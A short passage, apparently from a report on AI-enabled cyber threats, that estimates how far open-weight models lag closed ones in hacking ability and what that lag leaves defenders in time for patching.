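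How much time defenders have depends partly on how soon open-weight models catch up with closed ones. According to KBY Technologies, AISI's work suggests that open-weight models trail the best closed models by four to six months, and the NCSC expects them to have hacking ability like the Astra models' during 2027. Kimi K3's results showed that the lag varies by skill, and Woodward and Rogoyski describe the gap as "real but narrowing". Attackers who get past a closed model's safeguards or steal a defender's account won't have to wait for open-weight models to catch up.

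OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If the usual lag holds, an open-weight model that can solve Zero Energy will arrive between January and March 2027. A company that takes three months to install a fix has time for about one round of patching before then.
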